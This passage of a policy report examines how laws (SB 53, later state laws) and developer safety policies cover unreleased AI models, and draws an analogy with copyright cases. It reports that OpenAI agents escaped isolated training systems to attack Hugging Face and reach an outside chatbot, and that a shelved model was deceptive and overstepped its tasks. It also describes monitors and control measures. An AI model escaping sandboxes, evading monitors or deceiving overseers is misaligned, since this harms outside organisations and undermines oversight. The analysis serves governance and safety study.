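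The California Attorney General, who alone can seek penalties under SB 53, would not confirm or deny an investigation. Even if the Midas Project was right, a single violation would cost OpenAI at most $1 million. A company can also gain a lot from vague drafting, because it writes the framework, interprets it, and can amend it if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Outsiders noticed this possible breach by comparing the framework with a public safety report, but they would have no such report to check if a similar breach involved an internal model.

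Attorney General Rob Bonta has since announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, according to Mission Local. OpenAI has a separate duty to follow its framework, with a separate penalty, and Snow's conclusion about incident reporting does not settle whether it did so. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

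### Attempts to extend the law

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI wanted it to cover frontier models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor those models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of such attacks eighteen days earlier.

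OpenAI's definition would clearly have covered the Hugging Face attack, without requiring proof of deception, injury or catastrophic risk. But it was narrow enough to exclude agents that attacked only OpenAI's own systems, as some did in July, and a thief who copied the company's weights. It might not have covered the edits to the German forum either, unless the agents had also compromised confidential information.

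Calvin welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers, and he thought it helped for them to hear it from OpenAI. Others questioned the company's motives. The Next Web cites Pranav Dixit of Business Insider, who observed that OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, wrote of the industry: "You can’t complain about an irresponsible AI race while fighting commonsense guardrails."

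Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, raised the more practical objection that compulsory monitoring would raise costs for smaller developers and create a "moat" around established companies, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. OpenAI had similarly warned Newsom in 2025 that large firms could absorb compliance costs that young companies could not. Kimura accepted that the protections might be necessary anyway. California could address much of his objection by limiting the new duty to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, as SB 53 already does for internal use.

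In early September, the legislators behind the three state laws, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, called on leading developers to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework, a safety pact that independent third parties would verify. According to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), they did not regard the pact as a replacement for legislation, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond. Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

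OpenAI made its request ten days before California's legislative session ended, and the changes it sought do not appear to have become law. Newsom did sign two bills on AI auditing, AB 1405 and SB 813, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The bills create a system for certifying independent auditors, with a registry that must be fully operating by January 1, 2029, but they do not yet require any model to be audited, as de Boer explains in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*.

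In November *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, still listed fuller reporting of serious incidents among the improvements California needed (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). It described SB 53 as a critical first step whose effect would depend on early decisions, such as how detailed frameworks must be and how officials sort incident information. New York and Illinois will begin making similar decisions in January 2027. Their reporting deadlines will be shorter, but they will use the same definition of a critical safety incident, so a repeat of the Hugging Face attack could go unreported there too.

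## What have developers promised to do before using a model internally?

The largest AI developers have promised to protect the weights of unreleased models and to assess some of those models while they are still private. They keep changing their promises about internal use, which are looser than those about release. In 2026, Anthropic weakened its commitment to stop developing models it could not make safe, and OpenAI added checks on private training after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

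Most of these promises appear in frontier safety policies, which are published documents where a developer explains which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them.

### How a frontier safety policy works

METR proposed frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most of the policies set capability thresholds, abilities that would make severe harm much more likely, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon. The company tests its models against the thresholds. If a model reaches one, the company must put certain safeguards in place, and a named person or committee judges whether work can continue.

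OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last rewritten in April 2025, sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs security controls during development and strong safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards against severe harm during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". The High level therefore requires little beyond security for a model that never leaves the company. OpenAI's Astra model went through the framework's steps in the summer of 2026.

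OpenAI classifies a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached that level. After more tests, it classified Astra as its first Critical model, which it announced on September 1 in *Path to Astra*. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends which safeguards a model needs, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

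The method depends on the company testing early enough and well enough. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate policy from May 2026, treats the results of a single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools or instructions may reveal more. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold only because it could not rule this out.

### Anthropic

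Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. It keeps capability thresholds but no longer lists the exact safeguards each one requires, and instead describes how strong a developer's argument for safety should be. It also separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which the company does not commit to following alone.

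Anthropic's policy mainly requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must cover released models, and also any internal model that Anthropic considers significantly riskier than those in earlier reports because it might sabotage important work or could automate research. A model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research inside the company always counts. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that it has an internal model significantly riskier than any it has publicly analysed. The policy does not name a test that a model must pass before staff can use it.

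If Anthropic's staff start using a new model on March 1 and the company determines on March 20 that the model is significantly riskier, the analysis is due on April 19, seven weeks after use began. The policy sets no deadline for the determination itself, so the delay could be much longer. Still, the public would learn something about a model that Anthropic might never release, whereas the American state laws require only confidential summaries of internal-use risks.

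Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. The board and the trust must approve a Risk Report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' systems create much of the risk anyway.

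The largest change in 2026 concerned pausing. Under the original policy, Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Since the rewrite of February 24, 2026, the commitment has depended on competitors. Anthropic promises to delay development as needed in two situations:

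- It has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. The promise ends if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks. Anthropic must then match their level of safety before going on.

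Anthropic limits its commitment to pause because it thinks a careful developer that stops alone may make the world less safe. It expects that developers with the weakest protections would then determine how fast the field moves, and that the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The concern is reasonable, but the limit makes the commitment weakest in a close race between careless companies, when a pause might be most needed. The policy also says Anthropic would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

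The policy counts a model as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. A model also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 9 times. At double speed, two years of progress fit into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times.

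In July Anthropic clarified that steady or slowing progress would not meet this definition, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. That is close enough to the threshold that whether the conditional promises apply could depend on details of how progress is measured.

Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing security protections, which include measures against the theft of model weights. Since May 2025, its security standard has not required protection against sophisticated insiders, although an employee with privileged access may be well placed to copy an unreleased model. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic's policy recommends that the industry adopt controls strong enough to restrain even a company's chief executive, but Anthropic has not promised to do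 this alone.

Anthropic also plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by employees or models. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) has sections on monitoring during internal use, training and testing. The report argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is more likely to come from use inside the company than from customers' use. If that is right, a policy that concentrated on release would neglect the more likely source of this harm.

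### OpenAI

OpenAI's promises are spread over several documents. One of them, the Frontier Governance Framework, was written to meet OpenAI's obligations under California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. The framework's risk assessments apply to released models and "in some cases" to models OpenAI uses internally, where the danger is that a model gets around human oversight. The framework does not list those cases.

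The framework is more definite about unreleased weights. OpenAI encrypts them, monitors access to them, and uses controls such as requiring several people to approve access. The framework also describes running models in isolated environments that restrict outside connections by default. Two months later, OpenAI's agents found a way out of such an environment and attacked Hugging Face.

Under the same framework, OpenAI may approve a model for continued development and internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high, OpenAI says it will not deploy the model, but it does not explicitly promise to stop training it. The firmer rule about Critical models is in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI says covers practices that can go beyond its legal duties. Anthropic also uses separate documents to comply with SB 53. State law requires companies to follow the frameworks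 they publish under it, so the best-known promises may not be the easiest for a state to enforce.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework became more permissive about release in April 2025. OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model that posed more than a medium risk. The new version allowed it to consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released something similar, as Fortune (2025) reported. A forum critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the new text's attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it objected that the text was not much of a commitment, because it generally did not state how confident OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

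OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) gives a much clearer account of internal use. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a model to pass a safety review before it enters the next stage. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the stages in detail.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust training alone to prevent harm. It cuts frontier training off from the internet and uses its strongest models to search for ways to escape that isolation. OpenAI is cautious partly because of the scale of its research. In one project, it had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics.

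Internal deployment begins when staff use the model for ordinary work outside those isolated systems. The model can then reach the internet and OpenAI's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI regards this as a large change in risk. Before internal deployment, it tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions and how easily monitors can detect misbehaviour. It also replays records of past coding work to see how the new model would act. Employees are subject to the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons as users of the public version. OpenAI monitors all activity by its frontier models at this stage.

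This is close to what a law on internal deployment might require. But the document is OpenAI's description of its current practice, and the company alone decides whether a model has passed the review.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

In December 2025, METR found that the policies of Google DeepMind and Meta included conditions for halting development, while xAI's included conditions only for halting release. Meta was unusually direct, writing "we will stop development" if a model reached its critical risk threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. xAI described procedures that it "may utilize", which commits the company to very little.

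The policies also covered different dangers. Google DeepMind had thresholds for automated AI research and for misalignment, which are especially relevant to internal agents. xAI's policy covered malicious use and loss of control. Meta's thresholds covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, so a model would not have crossed any of them just by being able to automate Meta's own research.

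The December 2025 texts may understate what these three companies now promise, because SB 53 took effect a few weeks later and requires large developers to address internal use in their frameworks.

| Developer and date of policy | Tests before internal use | Security for weights | Monitoring of internal agents | Stopping training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No fixed test; public analysis within 30 days of finding a significantly riskier internal model | Yes, but the current standard excludes sophisticated insiders | Plans to log and analyse all critical development work | Delays in two situations that depend on competitors |
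| OpenAI, April 2025 to November 2026 | Yes, before use outside isolated research systems | Yes | Yes, for all internal use of frontier models with tools | Safeguards required during development at the Critical level |
| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Rules on when to test | Yes | Not among the elements METR compared | Conditions for halting development |
| Meta, December 2025 | Rules on when to test | Yes | Not among the elements METR compared | Stops if it cannot reduce a critical risk |
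| xAI, December 2025 | No rules on when to test | Yes | Not among the elements METR compared | Conditions for halting release only |

METR looked for nine elements that the policies shared, and monitoring internal agents was not one of them. All five companies promised to secure their weights, which protects an unreleased model from theft but does little to control what the model does when the company uses it.

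### What the companies have done

Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview went further than the current policy requires. Employees began using the model widely on the day the rewritten policy took effect. Anthropic's August Risk Report describes a review process before internal deployment, so the company seems to have kept the practice.

Tests before internal use can still miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) described a model trained to work on difficult tasks for long periods. During limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught. The company paused access and used the failures to design new tests. The limited use served as another test, and it worked because OpenAI was watching the model and was willing to withdraw it.

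OpenAI's largest changes came after the Hugging Face attack. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not monitored the main model involved because it underestimated what the model could do (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and was testing its safeguards on smaller runs before starting the largest one. Many experiments with Astra also had to wait until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems.

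At the same time, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it monitored every use with tools. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity at each piece of text it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. If an alert suggests that a model has broken through a critical security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models, which a company under commercial pressure might want to avoid.

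OpenAI wrote that its earlier monitoring had focused on internal deployment and frontier reinforcement learning runs. But METR reported in October that reinforcement learning runs were unmonitored when testing began (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*).

On September 20 an OpenAI agent in training exploited a badly configured network service to send questions to a chatbot outside the company. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but that OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. If this was the kind of alert that the August rule covers, staff far exceeded the 30-minute limit. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models until October 1 and added two further barriers. It has since built a central control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds after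 a person gives the instruction.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported on September 28. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. This is good evidence that a failed test can stop a commercial launch, but weaker evidence about internal use, because a company can cancel a release and still use the model for its own work.

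Anthropic announced on November 30 that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Pausing general release does not by itself stop training or internal use. If those continue, the pause lengthens the time during which the company's staff have more capable models than the public does.

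### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, made further promises on September 29, 2026, when they signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains.) Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

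A company that missed a deadline would break a promise but face no legal penalty. The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because companies must hire auditors a month before the standards are due.

It is unclear how far the accord covers internal use. An "internal" safety team works inside the company, but it may not review models before staff use them. Auditors could examine an unreleased model and the records of how employees use it, and the January standards could make this routine. But the measures announced in December do not include a specific check before internal use begins.

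### How far to rely on the promises

The policies cover some situations that most statutes don't. OpenAI's Critical threshold applies during training, and Anthropic's policy requires it to publish an analysis of a sufficiently risky internal model even if it never releases the model. The companies can also act faster than legislators. For example, OpenAI changed its monitoring within weeks of the Hugging Face attack.

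Developers can quickly strengthen or weaken their promises. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Some changes made the policy stricter: the Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic must disclose when it has removed material from the public version. But the February rewrite removed the commitment to pause regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic's board must approve changes and the company must publish them, so outsiders can see them but cannot prevent them.

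The companies also judge their own compliance. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. The change may have been sensible, but a company under an outside regulator would have had to convince the regulator of that.

Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes more judgment as models improve. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like. The people making these assessments work for the company, which benefits from using the model.

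Both companies have started to let outsiders check some of this work. Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review about once a year of whether the company followed its main procedures, but not of whether its decisions were right. The policy requires full outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or if the trust asks for it. In November OpenAI began hosting assessors from Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce to examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

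OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, goes further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a complete argument based on evidence, like those that aviation and nuclear companies prepare. OpenAI called this an aspiration and was still writing the framework. Regulators can reject safety cases in aviation and nuclear power, but so far nobody reading OpenAI's would have that power.

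## What does copyright law's treatment of private copying show?

Copyright law shows that legal duties can apply to a company's private work long before any release, but that they are hard to enforce until outsiders learn what happened. Outsiders cannot enforce most promises that developers make about unreleased models, but authors who sued Anthropic over books it had copied and kept in-house obtained a $1.5 billion settlement. The comparison with AI safety is limited because copyright protects owners from copying whether or not the copying endangers anyone.

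### Copying, distributing and possessing

US copyright law treats making a copy and passing it on as separate acts. *17 U.S.C. §106. Exclusive rights in copyrighted works* gives the owner one right to reproduce a work and another to distribute copies "to the public" by selling, renting or lending them. Someone who photocopies a whole novel and locks the pages in a drawer has reproduced it without distributing it. A person can also infringe the distribution right without copying anything. LawShelf, a legal education site, gives the example of a man who buys 100 DVDs from a wholesaler, not knowing that they are pirated, and sells them on the street.

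If he had kept the DVDs at home, he would not have infringed either right, because holding a copy does not reproduce or distribute it. This gap is narrower for digital files, since a company usually obtains a file by downloading it, which makes a copy, and training a model on the file makes many more.

Copying without permission is still lawful if it is fair use. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the market for the work. They are more likely to accept a "transformative" use, which gives the material a new purpose. The copier has to prove that the use was fair.

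UK law goes further than US law on possession. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a company infringes copyright if it possesses an infringing copy in the course of business and knows, or has reason to believe, that the copy is infringing. An infringing copy is usually an article that someone made in breach of copyright, but an imported article also counts if making it in the UK would have been a breach. A London design studio that knowingly keeps a pirated manual can therefore be liable even if somebody else copied it and the studio never shows it to a client.

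### The books Anthropic kept

In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave an unusually detailed account of copying inside an AI company. Three authors sued Anthropic for reproducing their books. They did not allege that Claude had ever shown users infringing text, so the dispute concerned only what Anthropic had done internally.

In early 2021 an Anthropic co-founder downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. The company later downloaded at least five million copies from the pirate site Library Genesis and at least two million from another, the Pirate Library Mirror. In 2024 it began buying millions of print books, cutting off their bindings and scanning the pages. Anthropic put all of these copies in a central library that it planned to keep forever.

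Engineers selected books from the library to train particular models. For each book, they made a working copy, a cleaned copy and a version converted into numbers, which they copied repeatedly during training. The authors argued that the finished model also held a compressed copy of their books, and Judge William Alsup assumed that it did.

On June 23, 2025, Alsup ruled that the training was fair use. He considered it highly transformative because Anthropic used the books to teach its models to write new text. He also gave weight to the fact that no infringing text reached the public. He ruled that scanning the purchased books was fair use too, because each scan replaced a paper copy that Anthropic owned and then destroyed.

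Alsup treated the pirated library differently, holding that each use needed its own justification and that storing millions of books in case they proved useful was a separate use from training. Anthropic had kept pirated books even after deciding never to train on them. He also doubted that a company could ever justify downloading books from pirate sites when it could have bought them, even if it trained on them immediately and then deleted them, but he did not need to decide that.

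Alsup rejected the idea that an exciting final product excuses every "back-end step, invisible to the public", a phrase from Anthropic's brief. He drew on a 1990s case in which the oil company Texaco copied scientific articles for its researchers. Describing the library as research did not help Anthropic either. Its lawyer had conceded at the hearing that "You can't just bless yourself by saying I have a research purpose". Alsup looked at what Anthropic did with the copies. Regulators could likewise decide whether an internal model qualifies for a research exemption by looking at what the developer does with it.

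Hundreds of engineers could open the library, and some had made copies for purposes other than training. Alsup left open whether those copies were fair use because Anthropic had supplied too little information about them.

Anthropic settled before a jury could assess damages for the pirated library. It agreed to destroy the files and pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works. The number of works is far below seven million partly because the files included many duplicates and works without a US copyright registration. In *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, Mills (2026) reports that the settlement won approval in July 2026 and calls it a benchmark for developers that train on unlicensed material. But Alsup had already found the training lawful, so Anthropic was paying for how it had acquired and kept the books.

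The sum was large because US law sets damages in advance. The owner of a registered work can usually claim at least $750 without proving any loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 480,000 works, damages could range from $360 million to $72 billion. By comparison, California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

### Does it help to keep the model private?

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided Kadrey v. Meta. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its Llama models. Chhabria also ruled that the training was fair use, but disagreed with Alsup on two points. He treated the downloads as part of the training, so they did not need a separate justification. He also thought unlicensed training would often be unlawful, because a model could flood the market with competing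 books. The authors lost largely because they presented too little evidence of this harm.

Chhabria did not resolve a separate claim about distribution. Meta had used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that often uploads pieces of a file to other users while downloading it, so a download that looks private can also be distribution.

The harm that concerned Chhabria depends on the model being released. A model that only employees can use is unlikely to flood the market for novels, so authors would find it harder to prove that training it was unfair. Alsup's emphasis on what reached the public supports the same conclusion. American judges can hold a company liable for private copying, but keeping the results private may strengthen its defence.

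The start-up Ross Intelligence made a similar argument and lost. It had trained a legal search tool on material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of court decisions that editors write for Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, a page tracking the case on the website ChatGPT Is Eating the World, lists the question on appeal as whether fair use protected Ross's "internal use" of the headnotes when its search engine produced only non-infringing outputs.

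On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit Court of Appeals ruled against Ross. It was the first US appeals court to address whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports that the judges called Ross's use "minimally transformative at best" and saw the training as an intermediate step towards a product that competed with Westlaw. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called the decision a disservice to fair use.

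The ruling confirms that a company can infringe copyright during training even if its users never see the copied material. It does not overturn Alsup's ruling, since it does not bind judges in California and Ross's tool found existing passages, whereas Claude writes new text. Ross also lost mainly because it was building a competing product. The judges did not have to consider a model that a company trains only for its own staff, and no American appeals court has settled that question.

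Another claim concerns a step before copying. According to Mills, Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October 2026, alleging among other things that it had circumvented technological protections. US law can treat breaking such a protection as a violation regardless of what the company does with the text afterwards.

### Is the model itself a copy?

If a trained model contains copies of its training data, a company might infringe copyright just by storing the weights. The same would apply to every checkpoint and backup, including those of models the company never releases. Judges in London and Munich, ruling a week apart in November 2025, reached different answers on whether a model contains such copies.

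In London, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK (*Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*). It then relied on the rules about importing, possessing and dealing in infringing copies. For this claim to succeed, the model had to be both an "article" and an "infringing copy", and Stability had to know or have reason to believe that it was an infringing copy, according to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), a Council of Europe body.

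Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a model's weights, could be an article. But she held that these weights were not an infringing copy, because they were the product of patterns learned in training and had never stored Getty's pictures. Mondaq, a legal publisher, quotes her as writing that the copying of pictures during development was "of no relevance". On this reading, a developer could copy millions of pictures abroad and then possess the resulting model in London without infringing UK copyright.

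Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025. It argues that an article can be an infringing copy without ever containing an actual copy. Tobitt (2025) reported that the judge who gave permission thought the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". The case reached the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

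Even if Getty wins, it might gain little control over private models. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that the weights entered the UK only with the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion. The weights for the web version stayed on foreign servers, which would presumably put them beyond Getty's claim. A developer could likewise let engineers in London use an unreleased model while keeping the weights in Texas. The EU AI Act would be harder to avoid this way, because its rule on own use depends on where people use the system.

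In the Munich case, GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine songs in response to simple requests. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the Regional Court found that the models behind ChatGPT had memorised the lyrics, and that this memorisation was itself a reproduction under copyright law. It ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics on any infrastructure in Germany. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), the order covers both the model and its outputs, and each breach carries a fine of up to €250,000. OpenAI also had to disclose how far it had reproduced the lyrics and how much it had earned from them, and to compensate GEMA.

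The two judgments conflict less than they seem to, because Smith found that Stable Diffusion did not store the pictures, whereas the Munich judges had evidence that OpenAI's models could repeat the lyrics. A model that has memorised a work may therefore contain a copy, while one that has only learned general patterns does not. Even memorisation may not decide a case. Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models had memorised books and still considered the training fair. The legal blog TechnoLlama found some of the Munich court's reasoning helpful and other parts unconvincing.

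OpenAI appealed to the Higher Regional Court in Munich in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026). The lower court did not refer the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, but it mentioned a pending Hungarian case, C-250/25, that could clarify the law, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. A Hungarian publisher is suing Google over its chatbot in that case. An adviser to the Court of Justice has suggested that Google could be liable for responses from Gemini that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The opinion may offer little guidance on unreleased models because it concerns responses to the public.

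If the Munich ruling is upheld, storing an unreleased model in Germany could infringe copyright even if nobody ever used it. GEMA would struggle to prove the infringement, though. It could show that OpenAI's models had memorised lyrics because anyone can ask ChatGPT for them, but it could not have asked a model on OpenAI's internal servers.

### Why the GNU General Public License waits for distribution

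Some copyright owners choose to leave private use alone. The GNU General Public License (GPL), a standard licence published by the Free Software Foundation, lets anyone use, copy and change a program, but anyone who passes the program on must also offer its source code, the human-readable text that programmers edit, under the same licence.

Version 3 of the GPL requires a company to share the source code only if it "conveys" the software, which means enabling other parties to make or receive copies. A company that uses its modified version only in-house does not have to share it, so an AI developer could modify a GPL-licensed program to manage its training runs, use it for years and keep every improvement secret. It could also give a copy to contractors who work on the program exclusively on its behalf. SB 53 makes a similar allowance for outside evaluators.

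The Free Software Foundation chose to allow private changes when it wrote the GPL. Copying and modifying a program normally require the owner's permission, so the licence could have required users to release the source code of every modified version. It doesn't because the Foundation thinks users should be free to adapt software privately without telling anyone. A duty to publish private changes would also have been nearly impossible to enforce.

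Online services exposed a weakness in this approach. A company can modify a GPL program, run it on its own servers and let millions of customers use it through a website. The customers receive results but no copy of the software, so the company has not conveyed anything. The Free Software Foundation addressed this with a separate licence, the GNU Affero General Public License, which requires anyone who modifies a program to offer the source code to all users who interact with it over a network.

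A law that applied only when copies are distributed, as the GPL's source code requirement does, would not cover most commercial AI, since ChatGPT's customers never receive the weights. Legislators have generally avoided this. Under SB 53, for example, giving customers access through an interface counts as deployment. This rule resembles the Affero licence and leaves a similar gap around internal use. If only a company's employees use a modified Affero program, the company has to offer the source code to those employees but not to the public.

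The Affero licence shows that drafters can change what triggers a rule when technology makes the old trigger ineffective. The GPL's history is less useful for deciding whether a rule should cover private use. The GPL's drafters wanted users to be able to study and change the software they rely on, and software that a company keeps to itself leaves outside users no worse off. But an internal AI agent that attacks another company's servers does harm outsiders.

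### How far the analogy with AI safety holds

Copyright law shows that regulation can apply before a company has a product. Anthropic first downloaded pirated books about two years before it released Claude in March 2023, and Judge Alsup held that a person who copies a book from a pirate site "has infringed already, full stop". Lawmakers could attach a safety duty to a private act in the same way, if they can define the act clearly enough for a company to know when it has performed it.

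A duty is much harder to enforce when it covers something that happens in private. The authors sued in August 2024, three and a half years after Anthropic's first download. American copyright owners have three years to sue, but most courts start counting only when the owner discovers the infringement or reasonably should have. Without this rule, Anthropic might have escaped liability for its earliest downloads by keeping them secret for long enough. A safety law with a fixed time limit could have the same problem if the public learned about an internal model only years later.

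Even during the lawsuit, the authors had trouble finding out what Anthropic had copied. The company objected to providing information about copies used for anything other than training "commercially released" models, and that objection covered unreleased models. It handed over a spreadsheet listing the data it had used for various models, then took it back. Alsup held the missing information against Anthropic, because a company that claims fair use has to prove it.

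Lawmakers could assign the burden of proof the same way. A developer that wanted a research exemption for an internal model would have to produce records justifying the exemption, and would lose it by refusing. This rule would help regulators only after they had begun an investigation.

Copyright also has an advantage over safety rules because authors and publishers have a financial reason to look for infringement. Statutory damages make it worthwhile for them to sue even when they cannot show a loss. The risk from a private AI model falls on the public as a whole, so before an accident there may be no particular victim with a reason to investigate or a right to sue. A safety duty therefore needs a public authority to enforce it.

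The two kinds of law also protect against different things. A developer could train a model entirely on licensed text, and copyright owners would have no complaint even if the model could help somebody build a biological weapon. Another developer could owe millions of dollars for training a harmless poetry generator on pirated books. If OpenAI copied novels without permission to train the research model that broke into Hugging Face, the novelists might have a claim over the training, but it would have nothing to do with the break-in.

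Copyright's rules on possession offer little guidance on whether developers should have duties as soon as they hold a dangerous model. American law can leave mere possession unregulated because a stored copy does the author very little harm. Storing a dangerous model's weights is a greater concern because someone could steal them. UK law does cover possession, but only when an article infringes copyright and the holder knows or has reason to believe that it does. A safety law with the same knowledge requirement could reward developers for not testing their models. Governments license explosives and dangerous pathogens because of the harm they can cause, and imposing duties on those who possess an AI model would need a similar justification.

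## Which general laws already reach private training and internal agents?

Data protection, computer crime, negligence and consumer protection law can all apply to a model its developer never releases. California officials decided that the state's AI statute did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, but in November 2026 the state's attorney general sued the company over the attack under two older laws that are not specific to AI.

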